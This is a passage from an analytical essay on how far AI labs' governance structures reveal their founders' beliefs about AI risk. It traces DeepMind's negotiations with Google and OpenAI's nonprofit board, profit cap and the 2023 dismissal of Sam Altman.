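
Rosenstock points out that the same public signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. A founder may therefore dislike how a trust affects negotiations with investors but still think the trust is worthwhile because of its effect on recruits.

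These benefits can grow as recruits and officials come to treat a structure as a mark of good character. Founders who aren't worried about AI risk then have more reason to copy it, which makes it weaker evidence. Rosenstock discusses this danger as "gamification". Other things being equal, an early adopter's choice is more informative than an imitator's, because the early adopter could not be sure that anyone would reward it.

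A structure's value as evidence depends on how much more often worried founders adopt it than unworried ones, not on its rarity alone. If only 4% of worried founders and 0.2% of unworried ones adopted it, the likelihood ratio would still be 20. The absence of a structure is not strong evidence of indifference either. In the first row of the table, it lowers the observer's estimate that the founder is worried only from 50% to 38%, because most worried founders do not adopt the structure. Rosenstock warns that signals requiring large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. If so, some of the founders who accepted the strictest limits may have built companies that failed or stayed small, and the famous labs are a sample of those whose limits still allowed them to compete.

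An observer can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent structures, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would together raise the observer's probability from 50% to 86%. But if founders who adopt one nearly always adopt the other, perhaps because the same lawyers recommended both, the second adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near the 71% that the first alone supports. OpenAI's charter, nonprofit board and profit cap are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence that its founders are sincere.

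### Which belief does a structure reveal?

Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and useless for another. Similarly, a governance structure can be good evidence of one belief about AI and poor evidence of another. A founder who limits a company might believe that AI will be very powerful, that it may be catastrophic, that investors will push the company in the wrong direction, or that rivals cannot be trusted. These beliefs often go together, but a founder can hold one without the others.

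In the earlier example, a profit cap stops the returns on a $10 million investment at $100 million. People who think the stake will never be worth more than $50 million give up nothing by agreeing to the cap, while people who see a 10% chance that it will be worth $10 billion give up $990 million on average. The cap therefore costs the most to those who expect AI to be enormously valuable, whereas in Spence's example the signal was easier to send for people who had the quality it signalled. A cap is still some evidence that its founders expected enormous returns, because sceptics would have little reason to negotiate a rule about money they never expected to see, though they might do so for publicity.

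A cap on investors' returns is weaker evidence that a founder fears catastrophe. Founders who think AI will be safe but will make a few companies extremely rich could want a cap just to share the money, and OpenAI's founders promised from the start to spread the gains widely. A cap may even work against safety. Strict safety standards often require giving up value today for possible gains later, and Weiss argues that investors with a limited upside become less willing to do this.

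Giving outside trustees the power to choose directors is better evidence of distrust, since it makes sense for founders who expect investors, or their own successors, to put profit first. But they may be worried about ordinary harms, such as addictive products or invasions of privacy, rather than extinction. They may also give up less power than the charter suggests. Weiss observes that people who control a startup's money, computing power or knowledge can influence its guardians without a formal vote, and founders usually have much of that knowledge.

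When founders give an outsider the power to stop a dangerous project, the most likely explanation is that they fear a catastrophe. Founders who thought the danger was imaginary would expect the outsider to use that power only in false alarms, and would need some other large benefit to accept it. An ordinary right to elect directors can also lead to a dangerous project being stopped, but only if the directors understand the danger and are willing to act.

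Founders who distrust their rivals have a reason to avoid limits on their own companies. Rosenstock argues that safe AI development may be a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot adopt better practices while their competitors ignore them. Founders who fear both AI and reckless competitors may decide that the safest course is to build advanced AI first, with as much capital and freedom as they can get. A founder with a weak charter could therefore be more worried about AI than founders with stronger ones.

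### A checklist for the cases

Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio for OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind directly. Three facts about each structure give a rough idea of whether it is closer to 20 or to 1:

- Who pays? A limit is better evidence if the founders lose money or power themselves. If the cost falls on investors, a buyer or future executives, it matters whether the founders had to offer something in return. The size of the cost also depends on what the founders expected at the time, and not on how valuable the company later became.
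- Who can undo it? If the founders can remove the limit alone, adopting it is almost no evidence of fear. If they need the consent of people who would profit from its removal, it is only a little better. Consent from a well-informed body with nothing to gain is worth much more.
- What else does it buy? Donations, recruits, goodwill from regulators and protection from investors all give unworried founders a reason to adopt the same structure. What matters is how valuable these benefits looked when the founders made the choice.

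## What oversight did DeepMind's founders seek from Google, and what became of it?

DeepMind's founders spent about seven years trying to give people outside Google a say over their most powerful AI. When they sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to an ethics and safety board. After that board failed, the founders asked for a new legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

Sebastian Mallaby gives the fullest account in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. He interviewed Hassabis for the book, so his version may lean towards how Hassabis remembers events. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* told part of the story in 2019 in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hassabis refused several requests for an interview, but Hodson spoke to 25 people. Most of them spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell who supplied the most important claims.

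### The promise in the 2014 sale

Facebook offered more money than Google, according to Mallaby. Hassabis turned Facebook down because he thought its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could also credibly promise enough computing power for DeepMind's research.

Mallaby and Hodson disagree about how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby describes growing money troubles and writes that Peter Thiel, an early backer, had decided by late 2012 to invest no more. If Hodson is right, the founders gave up ownership they could have kept, which is an odd choice for anyone afraid of a single corporation controlling AGI. If Mallaby is right, they had less choice, and the board was a way to keep some influence over a company they could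 no longer afford to run alone.

Descriptions of the board's powers also differ. The Economist reported at the time of the sale, in an article reposted as *Machine learning*, that the founders had asked for an "ethics board" to consider the appropriate use of machine learning in Google's products, which sounds like an advisory committee. Hodson's sources described a much stronger board, established by a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. They said that senior London barristers drew up the contract, that both companies signed it, and that it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. One anonymous source told Hodson that this gave DeepMind a solid legal basis for keeping control of the technology. Another said that all three founders sat on the board.

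If the second description is accurate, the agreement mostly restrained Google. The founders would have helped oversee their own work, so the board could protect AGI from Google without giving outsiders much power over DeepMind. The board also could not have used its strongest power until someone decided that DeepMind had built AGI, and people still disagree about what counts as AGI.

The founders also wanted to keep DeepMind's technology away from the military. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a July 2026 commentary, treats this as a condition of the sale.

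### One meeting at SpaceX

The board held its only known meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, listened to its plans along with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Four months later Musk helped launch OpenAI as a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had invited them in good faith and felt they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

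The meeting showed how hard it is to choose people to oversee an AI company. They need to understand the technology and have enough standing to resist a company as powerful as Google. In 2015 few people met both conditions, and those who did were likely to be investors or possible competitors. Overseers also need the same information a competitor would want. DeepMind could have required members to stay out of rival projects, but that might have excluded some of the best-informed candidates.

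The people Hassabis hoped to bring together disagreed about what to fear. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk strongly objected. A board with both views would have struggled to agree on when to stop a project.

Andreas Kirsch, a researcher quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, describes the 2015 gathering as one informal meeting and says the board was effectively abandoned afterwards. This seems to conflict with Hodson's report, four years later, of a board with legal control over AGI. Both accounts could be true if the contract remained in force while the board was inactive. But the founders kept negotiating for a better arrangement, so they evidently did not think the 2014 agreement was enough.

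### Project Mario

The founders' attempt to win independence was called Project Mario. Suleyman was the most eager of them to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Soon after Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, the founders proposed that nine people oversee DeepMind: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both.

If such a board decided by simple majority, it would need five votes to act. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed and each side voted together, the side that won over at least two of the three independent members would win the vote. If each independent member had a 50% chance of agreeing with DeepMind, DeepMind would win half the time. At 70% it would win about 78% of the time, and at 30% about 22%. Choosing the independent members would therefore have given either side a large advantage.

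The independent members would have been unable to block a project that DeepMind and Alphabet both wanted, because those two would have had six votes between them. The proposed board was a good way to settle disputes between the founders and their owner, but it would have offered much less protection if both came under the same commercial pressure, as they did after ChatGPT appeared.

By 2016 the plan had reached a *term sheet*, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the binding contract. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then resisted it, and Mallaby documents considerable tension between him and Hassabis around 2017. Pichai had business reasons, since Google had bought DeepMind and was paying for its research. According to Hodson, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and earned £54 million from work for other Alphabet companies. A separate DeepMind might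 have kept its best technology out of Google's products while Google kept funding it.

Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was more sympathetic to Hassabis, and Hodson described him as "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss". But Page was no longer active enough at Google to counter Pichai, who replaced him as head of Alphabet in December 2019. The founders had relied on the goodwill of particular people at the top of Google, and they had no binding agreement when those people stepped away.

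### The global interest company

The founders' most radical idea was to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company", a term with no legal meaning. Legally, it would be a *company limited by guarantee*, a form British charities and clubs often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. It has no shares and pays no dividends, so nobody can buy control of it or get rich from owning part of it.

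This would have removed the owner the founders worried about, but it would have left DeepMind with OpenAI's early problem of raising money without selling shares. Mallaby reports that the founders planned to raise $5 billion and that Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Hoffman had backed OpenAI after attending the SpaceX meeting, so his pledge would have made him an important supporter of two rival laboratories.

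DeepMind lost roughly $360 million in 2017. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted less than three years and the full $5 billion nearly fourteen. But the money would have run out much sooner, because the cost of training leading AI models rose enormously. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was about sixteen times the size of the founders' target. Even if Google had agreed, a global interest company would probably have needed a wealthy partner within a few years, and that partner could have asked for concessions.

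### Why the founders did not walk out

With a billion dollars on offer, the founders could have resigned, started again and tried to take colleagues with them. But Google, as DeepMind's only shareholder, would have kept the company's software, computers and research. The founders thought that research dangerous in the wrong hands, and they would have lost their influence over it by leaving, so a founder who feared AI could reasonably decide to stay.

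They had other reasons to stay. Hassabis disliked raising money and did not have to do it at Google. Hodson valued Hassabis's stock from the sale at around £100 million and reported that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when founders could leave with their full payment, but he thought Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his life's work. Hassabis also had a good deal of informal freedom. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, he turned down an offer from OpenAI to create a joint venture in advanced AI.

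Staying at Google weakened the founders' bargaining position. Hodson argued that the loyalty of DeepMind's staff gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, which would rather employ them indirectly than see them join Facebook or Apple. But that power depended on Google believing he might leave, and Google had more reason to doubt that each year he stayed.

### From the end of the talks to the merger

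Google had already shown that it could easily absorb part of DeepMind. In November 2018 it took over DeepMind Health, the unit under Suleyman that made software for British hospitals. The hospitals received only three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google's products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

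The wider negotiations ended in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that Google had called them off. DeepMind's leaders had suggested several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Under the earlier proposal, Alphabet would have had only three of nine seats. By then, Suleyman had left DeepMind, while Hassabis and Legg stayed.

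Two years later, in April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and said that the combination would speed up progress. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind. Hassabis told Mallaby at about that time that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The merger ended what remained of DeepMind's independence, but it gave Hassabis more influence over AI at Google because he became chief executive of the merged unit, Google DeepMind, with responsibility for the company's most capable AI systems.

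### How Google oversees DeepMind in late 2026

In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over its operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, who answers to a board elected by Alphabet's shareholders. Pichai said in a memo that the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI" (quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*).

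Google checks the safety of its models through its own procedures. Its *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes expert reviews before each launch that assess whether the safeguards are adequate. Google has moved some of the staff who do this kind of work in and out of DeepMind. In 2024, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, it moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind to bring them closer to where colleagues built the models.

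In August 2026 Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people back out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal concern that the transfer, which brings the team closer to Google's lobbyists, could reduce its independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. Among other things, the team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on the internal email announcing the change.

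A dispute over military work in 2026 showed how little power DeepMind's staff had to stop a decision by Google. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to keep Google from signing a contract that would let the US Department of War use Google's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also proposed a review body led by Dean. Google signed the contract, and Turner then resigned. By his account, Dean did not champion the review body, and Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before the signing.

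Dean left in August to start a public benefit corporation, with Alphabet as a founding investor. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom without leaving Google.

### How firm the evidence is

Much of the detail about Project Mario comes from Mallaby alone. The table shows who supports each of the main claims.

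| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The founders asked for an ethics board in the 2014 sale | The Economist at the time, Hodson and Mallaby |
| A signed contract gave that board control of AGI | One anonymous source of Hodson's |
| All three founders sat on the board | A second anonymous source of Hodson's |
| The board met once, in 2015 | Mallaby; Kirsch agrees, but may be repeating published accounts |
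| The founders proposed a board of nine and had a term sheet in 2016 | Mallaby |
| They planned to raise $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion | Mallaby |
| They sought a structure like a nonprofit's, and Google ended the talks in 2021 | The Wall Street Journal, as Singh summarises it, and Mallaby |

The Wall Street Journal reported the failed negotiations five years before Mallaby's book, so the general story is well supported. The $5 billion plan and the pledge are less certain, though they matter most for judging how close the founders came to leaving.

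### What the effort says about the founders' beliefs

Turning down Facebook's higher offer was the founders' clearest financial sacrifice, but they could have chosen Google for its computing power without any fear of AI. The later negotiations took years of work and damaged their relations with Google, which paid for their research, but independence would also have brought them large benefits. Hodson notes that Hassabis, like many founders, was reluctant to hand over a company he had built. A founder with no fear of AI might spend years trying to regain control of one, and a partial spin-out could also have brought shares.

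The terms DeepMind's founders requested are better evidence of their beliefs about AI risk than how hard they pursued them. A company limited by guarantee would have given them control but no shares, and a board with three outsiders could have overruled them if Alphabet agreed. Suppose that 80% of founders worried about AI risk and 60% of unworried ones would seek independence after selling a company. Learning that a founder did so should move an observer from 50% to only 57% sure that the founder is worried. If 30% of worried founders but only 5% of unworried ones would ask for a company without shares and with outsiders on its board, that request should move the observer from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the request for a global interest company is better evidence of worry than the wish to leave Google.

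The founders' own record with outside oversight is mixed. Suleyman set up an independent panel to review DeepMind Health, and one member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, said its freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken had expected. The panel dealt with patient data, so it offers little evidence of whether the founders feared AGI. But Suleyman could choose how much power to give its members, and by Bracken's reported account he gave them very little.

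Google could undo almost everything the founders obtained, because it owned DeepMind and employed the people who would have had to enforce the 2014 agreement against it. No founder has publicly tried to enforce it in court. This makes the agreement a poor safeguard, but it does not count against the founders' sincerity the way abandoning the agreement themselves would. They asked for more protection than they got, and Google refused. The refusal is evidence of what Google wanted, but not of whether the founders' fear of AI had changed.

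Hassabis still supports outside review, but in another form. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body within the US government that would test the most advanced models from every company and could coordinate a slowdown. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. The proposal fits a founder who still worries about AI but has given up on restraining one company alone. He now says that safety "isn't about governance structures". The proposal would also put Google at less of a disadvantage than the old ones, because its competitors would face the same rules.

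Hassabis himself helped to remove the limit on weapons. In 2018 he pledged not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles of that year excluded work on weapons. In 2025 he co-wrote the post that announced new principles without the exclusion, though Pichai may have left him little choice about the policy. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed, a claim Turner considers incompatible with the post.

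## What did OpenAI's nonprofit board and profit cap bind, and did they hold?

OpenAI's founders had no owner to persuade, so they could write their own rules in 2015. They revised those rules in 2019. The main test came in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman.

### The plan for a nonprofit

In a 2015 email, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world while its researchers got "startup-like compensation if it works". The email appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring.

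That November, Altman emailed Musk a more detailed plan, which OpenAI (2024) released during its legal fight with Musk. Under the plan, Altman, Musk and Sutskever would be the first directors and would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

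Altman wrote this in private, so it is better evidence of his views than a press release. But he was writing to a prospective donor who feared AI, which gave him a reason to offer safeguards whatever he believed. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* later listed the company's main safeguards, which did not include a veto on dangerous releases.

Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. The founders went ahead with the nonprofit, which raised $130.5 million from donors. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI could cost up to $10 billion, more than 75 times what the nonprofit raised.

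### The 2017 quarrel over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. His investment round would carry the right to choose four directors, against three for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected the board to grow to about 16 people and his influence to fall to 25%.

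Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on 20 September they told Musk that he would probably keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

Brockman and Sutskever, who had a good deal to lose, were privately making an argument about time-inconsistency. They accepted that Musk meant what he said but did not trust what he would want later. They applied the same argument to themselves, offering to give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable". They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they were thinking of financial returns two or three years away. Few documents from AI companies come closer to describing a temptation that a Ulysses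 contract would guard against.

The same email is less clear about Altman's motives. Brockman and Sutskever praised him for standing his ground against Musk while they gave way. They also said they could not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman may have resisted Musk's terms because he feared an AI dictatorship or because he wanted the job himself.

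Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. According to Brockman's notes from that autumn, Musk said he had supplied about 70% of the cash. His funding therefore gave him power over the nonprofit that was separate from his board seat. He resigned in February 2018, after the others rejected his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

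Musk's lawyers later used Brockman's notes to argue that the others had deceived Musk. One entry from November 2017 reads "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. In another, Brockman worried that if they claimed to be committed to the nonprofit and changed it three months later, "then it was a lie". Longer extracts in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that Brockman and Sutskever's first choice was a for-profit with suitable controls, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, then leaving to start again. OpenAI also maintained that Musk knew of their preference and that they never accepted his terms. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

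Each side chose its extracts to win a lawsuit, but both sets show that two years after choosing the nonprofit form, the founders already saw it as negotiable and cared more about who would control AGI. In January 2018 Brockman still wanted to try to remain a nonprofit because, he told Musk, OpenAI's duty should be to humanity and the "moral high ground" was its "biggest tool". The second reason would also appeal to a founder with no fear of AI.

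### The Charter's promise to stop

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

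When OpenAI began raising money from investors in 2019, it repeated that it might merge with such a project even if those investors got nothing back. Founders who thought a race to AGI was harmless would have had little reason to tell investors this, except to improve the company's reputation.

The promise, however, bound OpenAI only weakly. The Charter named no outside judge, so OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival was careful enough and how close it was to AGI. The details were left to "case-by-case agreements". Executives who wanted to keep competing could find fault with a rival's values or doubt its progress. OpenAI kept the Charter through its 2025 restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, but Euronews (2026) reported that the company left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026.

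### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 the founders created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI (2019) announced that these first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that any excess would go to the nonprofit.

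An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The cap would take effect only once the investor's stake was worth more than that. If the $10 million bought 1% of the company, the company would have to be worth more than $100 billion. If later share issues halved the stake to 0.5%, it would have to be worth more than $200 billion.

The table applies the original cap to four hypothetical stakes. For scale, it uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, as reported by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The calculations assume the company paid out each stake's full value at once.

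| Stake held for the original $10 million | Company value at which the cap takes effect | Investor's share at $852 billion | Nonprofit's share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $7.52 billion |
| 0.5% | $200 billion | $1 billion | $3.26 billion |
| 0.25% | $400 billion | $1 billion | $1.13 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $852 million | Nothing |

TechCrunch immediately reported that critics saw little difference between OpenAI and an ordinary startup because the profit cap was so high. OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. In 2020 Altman said that a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should own that value.

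That is an argument about sharing wealth. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that a company with unlimited returns might risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous" to get them. This safety argument works in some cases. Suppose a $10 million stake will be worth $500 million if the company takes its time, while rushing out a product gives a 10% chance of $10 billion and a 90% chance of nothing. Without a cap, rushing is worth $1 billion on average, so the investor prefers to rush. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so rushing is worth only $100 million on average and the investor prefers to wait.

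But the cap doesn't change the investor's incentive to rush if the prize is smaller. With a 60% chance of making the stake worth $1 billion, the gamble is worth $600 million to the investor with or without a cap, still more than waiting is worth. The 100-fold cap could discourage a reckless attempt to win an enormous fortune, but not an ordinary race to release a chatbot before Google.

### Who paid for the cap, and how it changed

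The profit cap limited what investors and employees with a stake could earn, but with a limit as high as 100-fold, the founders may not have had to offer them much in exchange for accepting it. The founders who held shares also accepted a limit on their own gains, though one high enough to leave them extremely rich.

Altman, by contrast, had no equity. He told senators in 2023 that he was paid only enough for health insurance, Fox News reported. Going without shares was a large sacrifice by Silicon Valley standards. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sutskever valued his own stake at about $7 billion, and a chief executive could normally expect at least as much as another founder. Altman's lack of equity is fair evidence that he was not running OpenAI for a share of its profits.

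His lack of equity is much weaker evidence that he feared AI or wanted limits on himself. A founder who mainly wanted to decide how AGI was built could give up the money and keep that power. Having no equity also does not rule out receiving some later.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower caps for later investors, who would take less risk. It negotiated each cap separately, and Microsoft, which committed $1 billion that July, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now". New investors therefore had much tighter limits than the first ones. Under an eightfold cap, for example, a $10 million investment could return at most $80 million.

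A later change loosened the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limit of 100 times the original investment would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The maximum return on $10 million would have passed $2 billion after four increases and $6 billion after ten. An investor who was still below the cap in 2025, and whose stake then grew by less than 20% a year, would never have reached it. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, so there is no way to know how much it would have given the nonprofit.

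### The board's powers

OpenAI described the cap and the board as parts of one design. By 2023 the board had four important powers and duties:

- Its directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission. Investors and employees signed agreements, headed by large purple boxes, that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business at one time, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
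- The board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences covered only earlier technology, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains.
- A majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the board could dismiss the chief executive.

The board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI looked valuable because it could end Microsoft's access to new technology. But a system might be dangerous long before it met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which was outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The company also weakened the board's discretion. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes confidential documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat a system as AGI once it had made $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it doesn't measure how intelligent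 or dangerous a system is.

The equity rule did not guarantee the board's independence from management. In 2019, five of the board's eight members did not work for OpenAI. One of those five was Hoffman, whose foundation had just invested. Several outside directors later left, and by November 2023, according to *Non-profit motives*, six directors remained. Three were the co-founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The others were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. At least four of the six had no equity, but only if Altman is counted.

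Three outsiders out of six could not form a majority. To dismiss Altman they needed the vote of one of his co-founders.

The board also depended on the executives for information. Toner testified in 2026 that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The board could hardly have considered delaying a product it did not know was coming. If Altman's 2015 plan for board consent had been in force, someone would at least have had to ask whether it covered ChatGPT.

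In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023) write in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that he repeated similar reassurances while he travelled the world to warn governments about AI.

### The dismissal of November 2023

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after other directors left. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear.

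The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* also shows that some of the preparation was thin. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check several of her claims with the people involved and told the lawyers that it had not occurred to him to do so. He still thought secondhand reports were useful, but said they should have led to further investigation. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati herself testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos".

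Relations on the board had already deteriorated over the CSET report that Toner co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's signals on safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner said that after it came out, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). By then, she said, the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and at one stage he supported her removal.

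The quarrel was about whom a director of OpenAI served. A director of an ordinary company who publicly praised a competitor's conduct would have to justify it, but a director whose duty is to humanity has more reason to offer such praise, particularly if the competitor has been more careful. Altman has rejected the accusation of dishonesty, telling the court in 2026 that there had been misunderstandings and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News.

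On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the weekend the company told staff that the reason was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance or anything related to its safety practices. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the directors to resign. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and the letter said Microsoft would also hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

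The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever described a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about the merger, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but he did not know which company had approached the other. OpenAI's Charter had promised something similar to a merger with a safety-minded competitor, although nobody is known to have invoked that promise. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, the other directors were more supportive, and Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

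OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and said that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company when he signed the letter supporting Altman's return. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner and McCauley left, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board chaired by Bret Taylor.

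### A breakdown in trust

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The firm concluded that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

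These findings contradict the former directors less than they first appear to. Toner told the court that the problem was a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", which doesn't require a dispute about a particular product. But directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them will struggle to judge whether a model is dangerous. WilmerHale's findings call for some caution because the firm worked for a committee of the board that had replaced these directors, although it also confirmed that their public explanation of the dismissal was accurate.

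The episode therefore tested whether OpenAI's board could remove a chief executive it no longer trusted. It is weaker evidence of what the board would have done if it had thought a model was about to cause a catastrophe. Employees might have supported the board if it had been able to present clear evidence of danger. Instead, it asked them to accept the loss of a popular leader without much explanation.

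### Legal power without staff or capital

Nobody legally overruled the board. The directors could have refused to resign and appointed anyone they liked to run OpenAI, but they could not have forced its researchers to stay. Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and had licences to its existing technology, so it was unusually well placed to hire those researchers and continue their work. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

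Microsoft's offer gave even directors who cared only about safety a reason not to hold out. Suppose such a director thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 3% if OpenAI keeps its chief executive, 2% if it replaces him and the staff stay, and 4% if the staff move to a company with ordinary shareholders. With these invented figures, dismissing him reduces the risk only if the chance of a mass departure is below 50%. Toner's reply to the executives makes sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped the work, but Microsoft was ready to continue it.

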